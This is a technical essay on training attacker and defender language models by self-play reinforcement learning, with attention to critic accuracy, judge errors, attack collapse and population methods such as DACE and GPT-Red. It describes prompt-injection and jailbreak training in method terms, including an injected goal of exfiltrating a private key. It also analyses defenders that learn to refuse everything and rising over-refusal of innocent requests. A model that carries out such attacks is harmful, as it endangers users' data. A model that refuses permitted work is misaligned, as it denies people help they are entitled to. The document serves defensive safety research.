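Long outputs make this worse because the ratio for a whole message is the product of its tokens' ratios. A common way to estimate how many fresh episodes the stored ones are equivalent to is to divide their number by the average squared ratio. If the token ratios are independent, each with mean 1 and variance 0.01, the average squared ratio for a 200-token message is 1.01²⁰⁰, or about 7.3, so a thousand stored episodes count as about 137 fresh ones. Including a 200-token reply raises the average squared ratio to about 54, and the thousand episodes then count as about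 19. Clipping the product reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias.

Liu, Chen and colleagues built the CoLLM-CC algorithm for cooperating models. It stores the probabilities for all the models but weights each model's update only by that model's own ratio. It empties its store at the start of each episode, so the models have little time to change between recording and use. The critic's loss contains no ratio. With an attacker and a defender, extra passes over stored replies would fit such a critic more closely to the old defender, so they could not bring the critic up to date.

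### Keeping the critic up to date

The simplest remedy is to make fewer passes over each batch, though this requires generating more episodes. Measuring how much the defender has changed can show how many passes are safe. Because the judge's score lies between 0 and 1, V(z, x) can't move by more than the total variation distance between the old and new defender, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of replies. That distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between them. If the KL divergence over whole replies is 0.01, V(z, x) has moved by at most about 0.07. An error of that size matters little when the attacker's advantages are around 0.2, but it could reverse the sign of advantages around 0.02.

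The critic can also learn faster. In the example above, closing 10% of the gap per batch instead of 5% would correct the ranking after 21 batches instead of 43. But random variation in individual scores would then affect the critic's estimates more. With one reply per batch to a message that works half the time, the standard deviation of its estimate would be about 0.11 instead of 0.08.

Alternating phases help most when the defender is frozen, because V(z, x) in the one-turn game is then a fixed target for the critic. Training the critic alone after a swap is most useful right after a defender phase, when the critic is most out of date. It is less useful before a defender phase, when V(z, x) serves only as a baseline. In attacks with several rounds, the attacker's updates also change later values, so freezing the defender doesn't completely fix the target.

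The program can also replace the critic's estimate with fresh samples. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) did this for single models solving mathematics problems. The current model wrote nine new continuations from each step of a solution, and their average score served as the step's value. Each round of training took up to twice as long for a 7-billion-parameter model and five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. The larger model still reached ordinary PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time, and the smaller one in a third.

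Sampling nine new replies to each attack message would estimate V(z, x) with a standard error of at most 0.17. In a long attack, both models would have to play out the rest of the conversation nine times from each point. Sampling new replies to only a few messages after each defender phase, then training the critic on the average result for each message, could save compute.

### How well value networks predict returns

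Kazemnejad and colleagues also measured the accuracy of PPO's value network by comparing its predictions at each step with the average score of 256 fresh continuations. For the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems, the share of predictions within 0.05 of that average started low and rose to only about 65%. In another test, the network had to pick the best of five possible next steps, and for most of training it did little better than chance.

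By the usual measure, the network had looked well trained. Explained variance compares the critic's errors with the variation in the returns G:

$$\text{explained variance}=1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(G-\hat V)}{\operatorname{Var}(G)}$$

Explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9 across the tasks. A critic can score this well without learning anything about the policy's choices. Suppose the attacker has two goals that come up equally often, with two equally likely messages for each. The messages succeed 2% and 6% of the time for the hard goal, and 94% and 98% of the time for the easy one. A critic that predicts 4% for both hard-goal messages and 96% for both easy-goal messages has an explained variance of 0.846, compared with 0.848 for an exact critic. But because it gives both messages for a goal the same value, the attacker learns nothing from it when λ = 0.

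A poorly initialized critic can also ruin training. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, studied a 32-billion-parameter model that wrote long solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They initialized the critic from a reward model, as is common. The reward model had learned to score only finished responses and gave lower scores to unfinished ones, so the critic's values rose as each response went on. This made the advantages of early tokens too high, and the model learned to write shorter responses.

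To fix this, they trained the critic on actual returns from a frozen policy before the main training began. They also used λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower λ for the policy. In their comparison, plain PPO solved 5.6% of the AIME problems, GRPO 35.8% and the corrected PPO 41.9%. Raising the policy's λ from 0.99 to 1, with the critic's targets unchanged, lowered accuracy from 41.9% to 29.4%, so a little bootstrapping helped despite the bias it adds, once the critic was better trained.

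A critic for an attacker and a defender could have the same problem if it started as a copy of the judge. A judge that reads an unfinished attack may score it as harmless because the harmful reply hasn't come yet. The attacker would then get credit just for reaching later rounds. Training the critic first on episodes between the two frozen starting models should prevent this, but the critic's values would be accurate only for that pair.

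*VAPO* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, combined these changes with several others. It sets the policy's λ according to the length l of the response:

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

With α = 0.05, for example, λ is 0.9 for 200 tokens and 0.99 for 2,000, so the weight on the final reward shrinks more slowly per token in longer responses. The full method scored 60.4 on the 2024 AIME, compared with about 5 for plain PPO and about 50 for DAPO, which has no critic. The method also changed the sampling and the policy's loss, so the gain can't all be attributed to the critic.

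Results from smaller models were less favourable. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each method. The average scores on several mathematics tests were 37.6 for VAPO, 37.5 for plain PPO and 38.5 for GRPO.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether PPO's critic detected when a solution was improving. At five checkpoints in training, they took 64 problems, eight responses to each problem and nine positions in each response, and estimated the value of each position by sampling 128 continuations. They then checked whether the critic's value rose and fell with the sampled estimate. The two moved in the same direction 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, compared with 50% for guessing.

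Sampling noise accounts for some of the disagreement, since the difference between two of these averages can have a standard error of about 0.06. But the critic did no better in a test that kept the policy frozen. It agreed with the sampled changes 50.5% of the time, and 51.2% when the test left out changes smaller than their estimated noise. An out-of-date critic can't explain this result, because the policy did not change during the test. Alternating phases alone would not solve the problem.

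Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that the critic's predictions stayed nearly flat within a response while the sampled values jumped. They trace this partly to the targets. When the only reward R comes at the end and λ is 1, every token in a response has the same target, and the critic's loss splits into two parts:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-\bar v)^2$$

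Here v_t is the prediction at token t, and the bar marks the average over the T tokens. The second part penalizes any variation within the response. This makes it easy for a critic with limited training to end up with flat predictions, but doesn't force it to, because the true values still give the lowest average loss over many responses. Neighbouring tokens also produce very similar updates, which adds to the effect. In FrozenLake, a simulated maze with known values, predictions became smoother and less accurate as the maze grew.

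Their remedy trains the critic at only three well-separated points in each response. Compared with ordinary PPO, this reduced the squared error by 36% at 30% of the way through the response, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. A message-level critic for attacks already makes only a few widely spaced predictions, which may protect it from some of this flattening. However, all these studies trained single models, mostly on mathematics, and none measured a critic's accuracy in a conversation between opponents.

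Wang and colleagues changed the critic's output instead. At each token, their critic predicts a change in the log-odds of success, and the running total gives the value:

$$\hat V_t=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t}f_i\Big)$$

Here f_i is the output at token i, and σ turns the total into a probability. With the policy frozen, this critic agreed with the sampled changes 52.7% of the time, which is still close to chance. Even so, full training with it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 37.5 to 45.9. The method assumes each episode either succeeds or fails, so the judge would have to give scores of 0 or 1.

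### When attacks almost never succeed

As the defender improves, the attacker's critic has to be more accurate. Suppose x₁ now succeeds 1% of the time and x₂ 2%. If the critic's errors for the two messages are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.05, it ranks them correctly only 56% of the time. The earlier example, in which a critic seemed useful, compared messages with 2% and 10% chances of success. With the same errors, the critic would rank those correctly 87% of the time.

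If the program also rescales advantages to a standard deviation of 1, it enlarges these errors. When λ = 0 and the two messages are equally likely, their true advantages are −0.005 and +0.005, and the critic's errors account for about 99% of the variation in the attacker's signal. The errors can persist from batch to batch, repeatedly pushing the attacker towards messages that the critic overrates.

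More accurate predictions would barely reduce the critic's loss. Predicting 1.5% for both messages gives a squared error less than 0.2% higher than predicting each message's value exactly. Fresh samples do not easily solve the problem either, because the defender would have to write about 1,200 replies to each message before the measured difference between the messages was twice its standard error.

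A judge that gives partial scores for partly harmful replies can provide more signal. Another option is to train the critic on log-odds with a logarithmic loss, because 1% and 2% are as far apart in log-odds as 50% and 67%. Wang and colleagues found that a logarithmic loss improved ordinary PPO on mathematics, although it can't add information the episodes don't contain. The program should also set a minimum for the standard deviation it divides by, so that tiny differences don't produce full-sized updates.

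### How judge errors spread through the critic

The critic learns to predict the judge's scores, including the wrong ones. Random mistakes do limited damage. If the judge reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, a message with a true success rate of V gets an average score of 0.1 + 0.8V. The differences between messages' average scores shrink by a fifth, but the messages keep the same ranking, and the critic averages out the added noise.

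Systematic mistakes are more serious. Suppose the judge marks 30% of safe replies containing chemical terms as harmful. A chemistry message that really succeeds 5% of the time then gets an average score of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3, or about 0.34. Training then rewards the attacker for the judge's mistakes, with or without a critic.

The critic can extend the error to messages that the judge scores correctly. Suppose another kind of chemistry message also succeeds 5% of the time but leads to replies without the misleading terms. If both kinds are equally common and the critic can't tell them apart, it predicts about 0.19 for both. With λ = 0, the attacker gets too much credit for the second kind even though the judge scores it correctly. With λ = 1, the judge's actual scores would correct the error for the second kind, but not the judge's original mistake on the first.

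The judge's false alarms matter most when few attacks succeed. If 1% of attacks succeed and the judge also marks 1% of safe replies as harmful, about half of the recorded successes are mistakes. The critic and the attacker may then learn more about the judge's weaknesses than about the defender's.

After a developer corrects the judge, the critic stays inaccurate for a while because the critic's weights still reflect the old scores. The developer can have people or a stronger judge check the messages that the critic rates highest, then rescore the stored transcripts and retrain the critic on them.

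### Checks during training

A falling critic loss is not enough to show that the policies are learning well. Lyu and colleagues note in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that learning values stably and learning policies stably are separate matters. The following checks test whether the critic's values are accurate enough for the updates that use them.

Explained variance pooled across roles can be high even when the critic predicts only each role's average return. If the attacker's returns average 0.05 and the defender's 0.95, such a critic has a pooled explained variance of 0.81, but zero within each role. The program should therefore calculate explained variance separately for each model and round, and also among messages written for the same goal.

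**Fresh-sample estimates of V.** To test the critic, the program can have the current defender write 64 new replies to each of 100 messages, then compare each message's average score with the critic's value. Some of the squared difference comes from sampling. If the judge gives scores of 0 or 1 and a fraction p of the n replies to a message score 1, the program should subtract p(1 − p)/(n − 1) from that message's squared difference before averaging across messages. Repeating the test with a saved copy of an earlier defender helps identify the cause of any remaining error. If the critic's values match the earlier defender's scores better, the critic is probably out of date. If they match neither defender's scores, the critic needs better training or better inputs.

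The program can measure **sign agreement**, which is how often the critic and the fresh samples agree on which of two messages written for the same goal works better. It should leave out pairs whose sampled difference is less than about twice its standard error. If agreement is near 50%, the attacker should not bootstrap from the critic, however high the explained variance is.

**Calibration on new attacks.** The program can group recent messages by the critic's predicted success rate and compare each group's predicted rate with its actual rate. If messages with predictions between 20% and 30% succeed only 5% of the time, the critic overrates them. This check should use tactics that the attacker has just started using or that the developer has kept out of the critic's training, because the critic may be accurate on familiar attacks but wrong about new ones.

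If the critic fails these checks, the developer can pause the attacker's updates while the critic trains on new episodes, or set λ to 1 and use the actual scores. For a one-turn attack, the developer can also return to averaging scores over groups of fresh replies until the critic's ranking improves.

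## When correct advantages still train the wrong behaviour

A critic that passed all these checks could still train a bad defender. Even an exact advantage is calculated against the current attacker, so it doesn't measure how the defender would do against a different one. It also doesn't include anything the reward leaves out. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024) makes the dependence on the opponent explicit by defining the attacker's advantage in games against a frozen copy of the current defender.

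Suppose the attacker sends a common message in 99% of episodes and a rare one in 1%, and the defender replies harmfully to each 5% of the time. An update lowers the harmful-reply rate to 2% for the common message but raises it to 40% for the rare one, because the same weights affect both replies. The average harm score falls from 0.05 to about 0.024, so exact advantages favour the update. A new attacker that sent only the rare message would then succeed 40% of the time.

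Researchers have found weaknesses of this kind in simpler games. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), newly trained adversaries beat strong self-play policies in simulated robotics games by confusing them rather than by playing well in general. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) tested Simple Push, a small game with an attacker and a defender. An adversary trained to defend against a fixed self-play opponent earned almost twice the return of the original self-play defender.

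### Why exact gradients can go in circles

In the earlier game with payoffs ab and −ab, both players follow exact gradients, so a better critic could not improve those gradients. The players still spiral away from the equilibrium when they update simultaneously. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't bring the players closer to the equilibrium. With a step size η of 0.01 instead of 0.1, they take 1,000 steps instead of 100 to go about as far around the equilibrium, and their distance from it grows by 5% instead of 64%. In attack training, the equivalent would be the attacker switching to a new tactic, the defender learning to resist it but forgetting how to resist the old one, and the attacker then switching back.

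Alternating steps keep the distance roughly constant, which makes averaging useful. Each of the defender's steps subtracts η times the attacker's current number, so after T steps:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t=\frac{b_0-b_T}{\eta T}$$

With alternating steps, b stays within a fixed range, so the attacker's average choice approaches the equilibrium value of zero as T grows. The defender's average does too. With simultaneous steps of a fixed size, b eventually grows faster than T, and both averages move away from zero.

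Averaging language models' behaviour is different from averaging their weights. A developer could save several versions of the defender and pick one at random for each conversation. This would average their probabilities exactly, but the developer would have to store and run all of them. A moving average of weights, as in AdvGame, takes less memory, but the argument above doesn't apply to it.

Regularization adds a penalty for moving away from some reference point. If each player loses τ/2 times the square of its own number, a simultaneous step multiplies the distance by:

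$$\sqrt{(1-\eta\tau)^2+\eta^2}$$

With η and τ both at 0.1, the distance shrinks by 39% over 100 steps. With τ at 0.05, the distance barely changes, and with a weaker penalty the players still spiral outwards. This penalty happens to pull both players towards the equilibrium. If it pulled the attacker towards 1 instead, the players would settle away from the equilibrium, near a = 0.01 and b = −0.10. A KL penalty has the same drawback, because its reference is normally the starting model, which is unlikely to be at equilibrium.

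One remedy is to move the reference slowly during training, as in the family of methods behind DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego at master level. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) found that when these methods are used in small games with many equally good equilibria, the choice of reference can determine which one training reaches. These equilibria all earn the same payoff against a best-responding opponent and differ only against fixed opponents that play less well.

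### Training for the worst opponent

M3DDPG, a minimax version of MADDPG, changes what the critic's values mean for the update. It trains each agent as if the others would choose the actions that are worst for it:

$$\max_{\pi_i}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{a_{-i}}Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})\Big]$$

This objective would reject the update in the first example, because the harm rate for the worst message rises from 5% to 40%. Searching every possible action takes too much computation, so M3DDPG starts from the other agents' actual actions and moves them a small step in the direction that lowers Q_i. This finds a nearby bad case, which may not be the worst one. M3DDPG's agents outperformed MADDPG's in small simulated games, which is weak evidence about language models.

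This small step, like MADDPG's update for smoothly varying actions, doesn't carry over to text. A training program could instead sample 16 messages for a goal, use V(z, x) to predict which would do the most harm, and train the defender on that one. A centralized critic would suit this task because the defender would have to answer only one of the 16. But picking the highest estimate favours messages whose harm the critic overestimates. If all 16 are equally effective and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest estimate will be about 0.09 too high on average. The defender would still learn from the judge's actual score, so the main drawback would be wasted episodes.

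A worst-case objective also makes refusal more attractive. If the reward measures only safety, no reply has a better worst case than a refusal.

### The defender that always refuses

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, studied zero-sum safety games in which one model plays both attacker and defender. They found that this training can reach equilibria with defenders that always refuse or with "oracle-like defenders". *Reflections and Fragments* extends the argument to attacks over several turns.

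In the game that *Reflections and Fragments* analyses, every user is malicious, and the defender gets −1 if the conversation ends up harmful and 0 otherwise. The proof assumes that a conversation in which the defender refuses every message is never harmful. A defender that always refuses therefore gets 0, the highest possible payoff, against every attacker. The attacker also gets 0 whatever it writes. Neither can gain by changing strategy, so the two are at equilibrium. Refusing is also a best response to every possible message, so this defender meets the stricter condition that MAGIC uses. The proof doesn't depend on whether the models share weights, so training two separate models doesn't rule out this equilibrium.

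If the reward ignores usefulness, even an exact critic would help train the defender to refuse everything. Suppose the judge gives 1 for a harmless response and 0 for a harmful one. The defender refuses a message half the time and otherwise gives a useful reply, which turns out to be harmful in 2% of cases. The expected reward is 0.99, so a refusal has an advantage of +0.01 and a useful reply has an average advantage of −0.01. On average, updates therefore favour refusing. Once the defender always refuses, every advantage is zero and the judge's scores no longer train either model.

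Leal's results suggest that the reference model could matter here. In a game that scores only safety, a defender that refuses everything earns the same payoff as one that gives only safe, useful answers, so a penalty for drifting from a helpful starting model might favour the useful defender. But Leal studied games small enough to solve exactly, and a language model's useful answers are rarely perfectly safe.

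The usual solution, as in AdvGRPO, is to reward the defender for answering safe requests. Yu and colleagues penalize the defender for refusing a safe request and for failing to refuse an unsafe one. Always refusing is then no longer the best policy, but the advantages are correct only for the mix of requests used in training.

Suppose 10% of malicious users and 5% of innocent users send the same ambiguous request. If half the training episodes are malicious, two-thirds of the users who send this request in training are malicious. If only 1% of real users are malicious, about 2% of those who send it after release are. A defender that earns 1 for refusing a malicious user or helping an innocent one, and 0 otherwise, would learn to refuse the request in training, even though helping would nearly always be right after release. A developer could give the innocent episodes more weight, but the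 right weight depends on how common and how serious each kind of mistake is.

A defender may also be unable to tell harmful requests from innocent ones. *Reflections and Fragments* studies mosaic attacks, which split a harmful goal into questions that each look innocent. The same question might be part of ordinary research in one conversation and supply the last detail needed for a harmful plan in another. The paper proves that when such a question exists, a defender that sees only the current message can't be both perfectly safe against the attack and useful in the innocent conversation. Remembering a fixed number of recent messages doesn't solve the problem in general, because the revealing detail may have come earlier. A centralized critic that knows the attacker's goal can tell the two conversations apart, but this limit remains because the defender no longer has the critic after training.

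The paper's solution is a "watchman", a running record that the defender can consult. If m pieces of information matter, an exact record may need 2^m possible states, which fit in m bits of memory. The paper also proposes considering only defenders that allow no harmful conversations, and choosing the one that is most helpful in the worst case. Under further assumptions, a defender with an exact watchman achieves this. The experiments train attackers and defenders with GRPO but don't build an exact watchman.

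The training set in those experiments included innocent prompts, but the defenders still refused more innocent requests on other test sets. Training a 35-billion-parameter Qwen defender reduced the untrained attacker's success rate from 17.0% to 7.7% on held-out prompts from the training collection, and refusals of innocent prompts rose by only 0.3 percentage points. On WildJailbreak, however, refusals of innocent prompts rose from 1.4% to 6.7%. For a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, they rose from 0.1% to an average of 10.6%, with large differences between checkpoints. Rewarding helpfulness on familiar innocent requests may therefore do less to prevent refusals of unfamiliar ones.

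### Attack collapse and forgetting

Exact advantages don't discourage an attacker from repeating a few tactics while those tactics still work. DACE, the system that Yu and colleagues built, sorts attacks into 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack. With p the share of attacks in each cell and H the entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread, the attacker has collapsed when:

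$$\frac{H(p)}{\log 120}<\tau_{\text{collapse}}$$

The left-hand side is 1 when the attacks are spread evenly over all the cells and 0.29 when they are spread evenly over only four.

DACE's measure of forgetting is the average change in the success rates of old attacks between an earlier time t₀ and a later time t:

$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{ASR}_t(x)-\text{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big]$$

ASR is the attack success rate. Forgetting has occurred when F rises above a small tolerance.

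To prevent collapse, DACE gives the attacker a bonus for using neglected cells. The program calculates how much an attack would increase the entropy of the stored collection, then divides this by the largest increase any single attack could produce. An attack in the emptiest cell therefore earns the full bonus even when the collection is large. A failed attack earns half the bonus of a successful one, so the attacker has some reason to explore.

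DACE trains with GRPO, but a program with a critic could use the same bonus. The novelty part depends only on the message and the stored collection, so the program can calculate it as soon as the attacker writes the message. If the attack has probability V(z, x) of succeeding, the expected bonus is the novelty part multiplied by 0.5 + 0.5V(z, x). The critic therefore needs to predict only the judge's score, and its predictions do not go out of date when the collection grows.

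To prevent forgetting, DACE mixes new attacks with old ones when it trains the defender. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also replays past failures, but Yu and colleagues object that its method for choosing them relies on individual judge scores, so one lucky refusal can make a dangerous attack look harmless. DACE instead counts each stored attack's successes s and failures f, and estimates its threat as:

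$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

The program multiplies both counts by 0.9 at the start of each round, so old results gradually matter less. To choose which attacks to replay, it draws a random value for each attack from the range its counts make plausible and takes the attacks with the highest values. This favours known threats but sometimes picks an attack whose effect is uncertain. The program deletes an attack when its estimate falls below 0.45 and its counts add up to more than 2. A new attack starts with one success and an estimate of 0.67. If the defender resists it in the next round, the estimate falls to about 0.49 and the attack stays. A second failure a round later lowers the estimate to about 0.38, and the program deletes the attack.

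When Yu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time against DACE's defender and 19.8% against MAGIC's. DACE's defender also complied with 99.4% of the innocent requests in WildJailbreak, compared with 96.8% for MAGIC's. The model that judged these replies had also provided DACE's training rewards, but DACE kept its lead under two other judges. In a separate test with GPT-4o as judge, the automated attack AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 42.8% of the time against DACE's defender and 54.7% against MAGIC's. Attacks over several turns still succeeded against DACE's defender for 79.1% of harmful goals, down from 94.9% before training.

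How much more varied DACE's attacks appear than MAGIC's depends on the measure. In the last 15 training steps, DACE's attacks covered 88% of the cells and MAGIC's covered 46%. But on the entropy measure used to define collapse, DACE scored 0.72 and MAGIC scored 0.71. DACE's attacks therefore reached many more cells without being spread much more evenly.

Testing each attacker against defenders it had not trained with showed a clearer difference. The numbers are success rates on 600 harmful requests:

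| Attacker | Average of four unseen defenders | MAGIC's defender | DACE's defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.5% | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| MAGIC, step 150 | 43.9% | 7.7% | 4.0% |
| MAGIC, step 300 | 14.3% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| DACE, step 150 | 63.5% | 15.0% | 4.5% |
| DACE, step 300 | 67.7% | 16.3% | 5.3% |

MAGIC's attacker became worse than an untrained one, while DACE's kept improving against unseen defenders. Yu and colleagues reasonably interpret the low numbers in the last column as a sign of a strong defender, but the untrained attacker succeeded about twice as often against that defender as DACE's own attacker did. The defender may have become especially good at resisting the kinds of attack it trained against, in which case testing it only against its training partner would make it look safer than it is.

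Yu and colleagues also tested saved attackers and defenders from different rounds against each other. Attackers from earlier rounds never succeeded more than 1.88% of the time against later defenders. This is good evidence that the defender had not forgotten how to resist those attackers.

### GPT-Red and its many defenders

OpenAI used a population of defenders in what *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes as the largest documented safety training run for a language model. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, specializes in prompt injection, in which an adversary hides instructions in something like an email or a web page to take over the model that reads it.

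Each episode of the self-play method starts with a task, a defender from the population, a place to insert the attack and a goal for the attacker, such as sending a private key to an outside address. The attacker can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. The program checks that the attack follows the rules and gives an invalid one no reward. It then inserts a valid attack into the defender's task, lets the defender continue, and scores both sides. In prompt-injection tasks, the defender earns its reward for ignoring the attack and completing the original task, so it can't earn that reward by refusing to do anything.

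In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tactics. Wallace and colleagues found that adding defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, encouraged the attacker to look for each one's weaknesses. To check this, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to each defender. Because the population included especially robust models, the comparison with a single defender doesn't separate the effect of having more defenders from the effect of having better ones.

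In smaller experiments with two learning models, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every saved version of the defender. Attackers trained without a learning defender did worse against defenders they had not trained against. Defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those trained against a frozen model prompted to attack, which is the opposite of MAGIC's result.

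OpenAI then used attacks written by GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of one set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each general area and all tasks in which an agent writes code. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in these held-out tests, and 89% in the best case. It resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate the model's private reasoning, while GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%. After correcting one grading mistake, the researchers found that GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a set written by people.

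When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 directly, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. But GPT-Red had only trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test.

The GPT-Red paper describes the updates only as reinforcement learning on episodes and their rewards. It doesn't name an advantage estimator or mention a critic, so GPT-Red is evidence for training against a population but not evidence for or against a centralized critic.

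### What a population requires of a centralized critic

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, also used populations of attackers and defenders to prevent collapse. In an example they cite from earlier work, an attacker trained against a fixed defender asked about stealing in 54.7% of its messages and about killing in 23.1%. Their method looks for the strongest mixture of models on each side and rewards variety among the attackers.

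A critic that doesn't know which defender is playing can learn only the average value over the population. Suppose two defenders appear equally often, and two messages work differently on them:

| Message | Success against defender 1 | Success against defender 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| x₂ | 10% | 70% | 40% |

If the attacker has identified defender 1 by testing drafts, it should send x₁. A critic given neither the defender's identity nor the test results assigns both messages a value of 0.4. With λ = 0, the attacker gets no credit for choosing x₁. For larger λ, the average estimates for the two messages differ by 0.6λ, so the attacker gets full credit only at λ = 1. A critic given the defender's identity assigns the messages values of 0.7 and 0.1, and the attacker can learn to adapt its attacks as GPT-Red did.

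If the attacker can't identify the defender, it can't adapt, and 0.4 is the right average value for either message. Giving the critic the defender's identity would then leave the average update unchanged but make the bootstrapped values switch between 0.7 and 0.1, adding 0.09 to their variance.

The defenders need the identity for a different reason. After x₁, defender 1 has a value of 0.3 and defender 2 has 0.9. Using their average, 0.6, as the baseline for both adds 0.09 to the variance of the advantage, although it doesn't introduce bias in a one-turn game. In a longer attack, the program may also bootstrap from these averages, and could then penalize or reward a reply for what the other defender would have done next.

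The simplest solution is to include a label for each defender in the critic's input. This works for a fixed population, but the label "defender 3" means something different after defender 3 has trained for another thousand steps, and a new defender has a label that the critic was not trained on. A developer could instead test each defender regularly on the same 50 messages and give the critic the results. Defenders that behave alike would have similar results, so the critic could apply what it learned about one to another. The test messages would have to cover the weaknesses that matter, or the critic could not distinguish defenders that differ in those weaknesses.

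In a one-turn game, the critic doesn't need the attacker's identity as an input, because the defender's expected score for a given message doesn't depend on who wrote it. A replayed message from an old attacker can therefore train the current defender with the same baseline, V_D(z, x). In a longer attack, the attacker's identity matters because different attackers may continue the same conversation differently. If an old attacker writes the opening and the current one takes over, the critic's input must include the switch, and the program should not train the current attacker on the opening as if it had written it.

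A group baseline accounts for the defender when every attack message in the group faces the same one. If the group mixes defenders, an attack may look good only because it met a weaker one. Choosing one defender for the whole group before sampling prevents this. A critic can learn from single episodes with different defenders, but each defender then supplies only a fraction of the critic's training data. With nine defenders chosen equally often, each appears in about 11% of episodes, so the critic may take longer to adjust when one of them changes.
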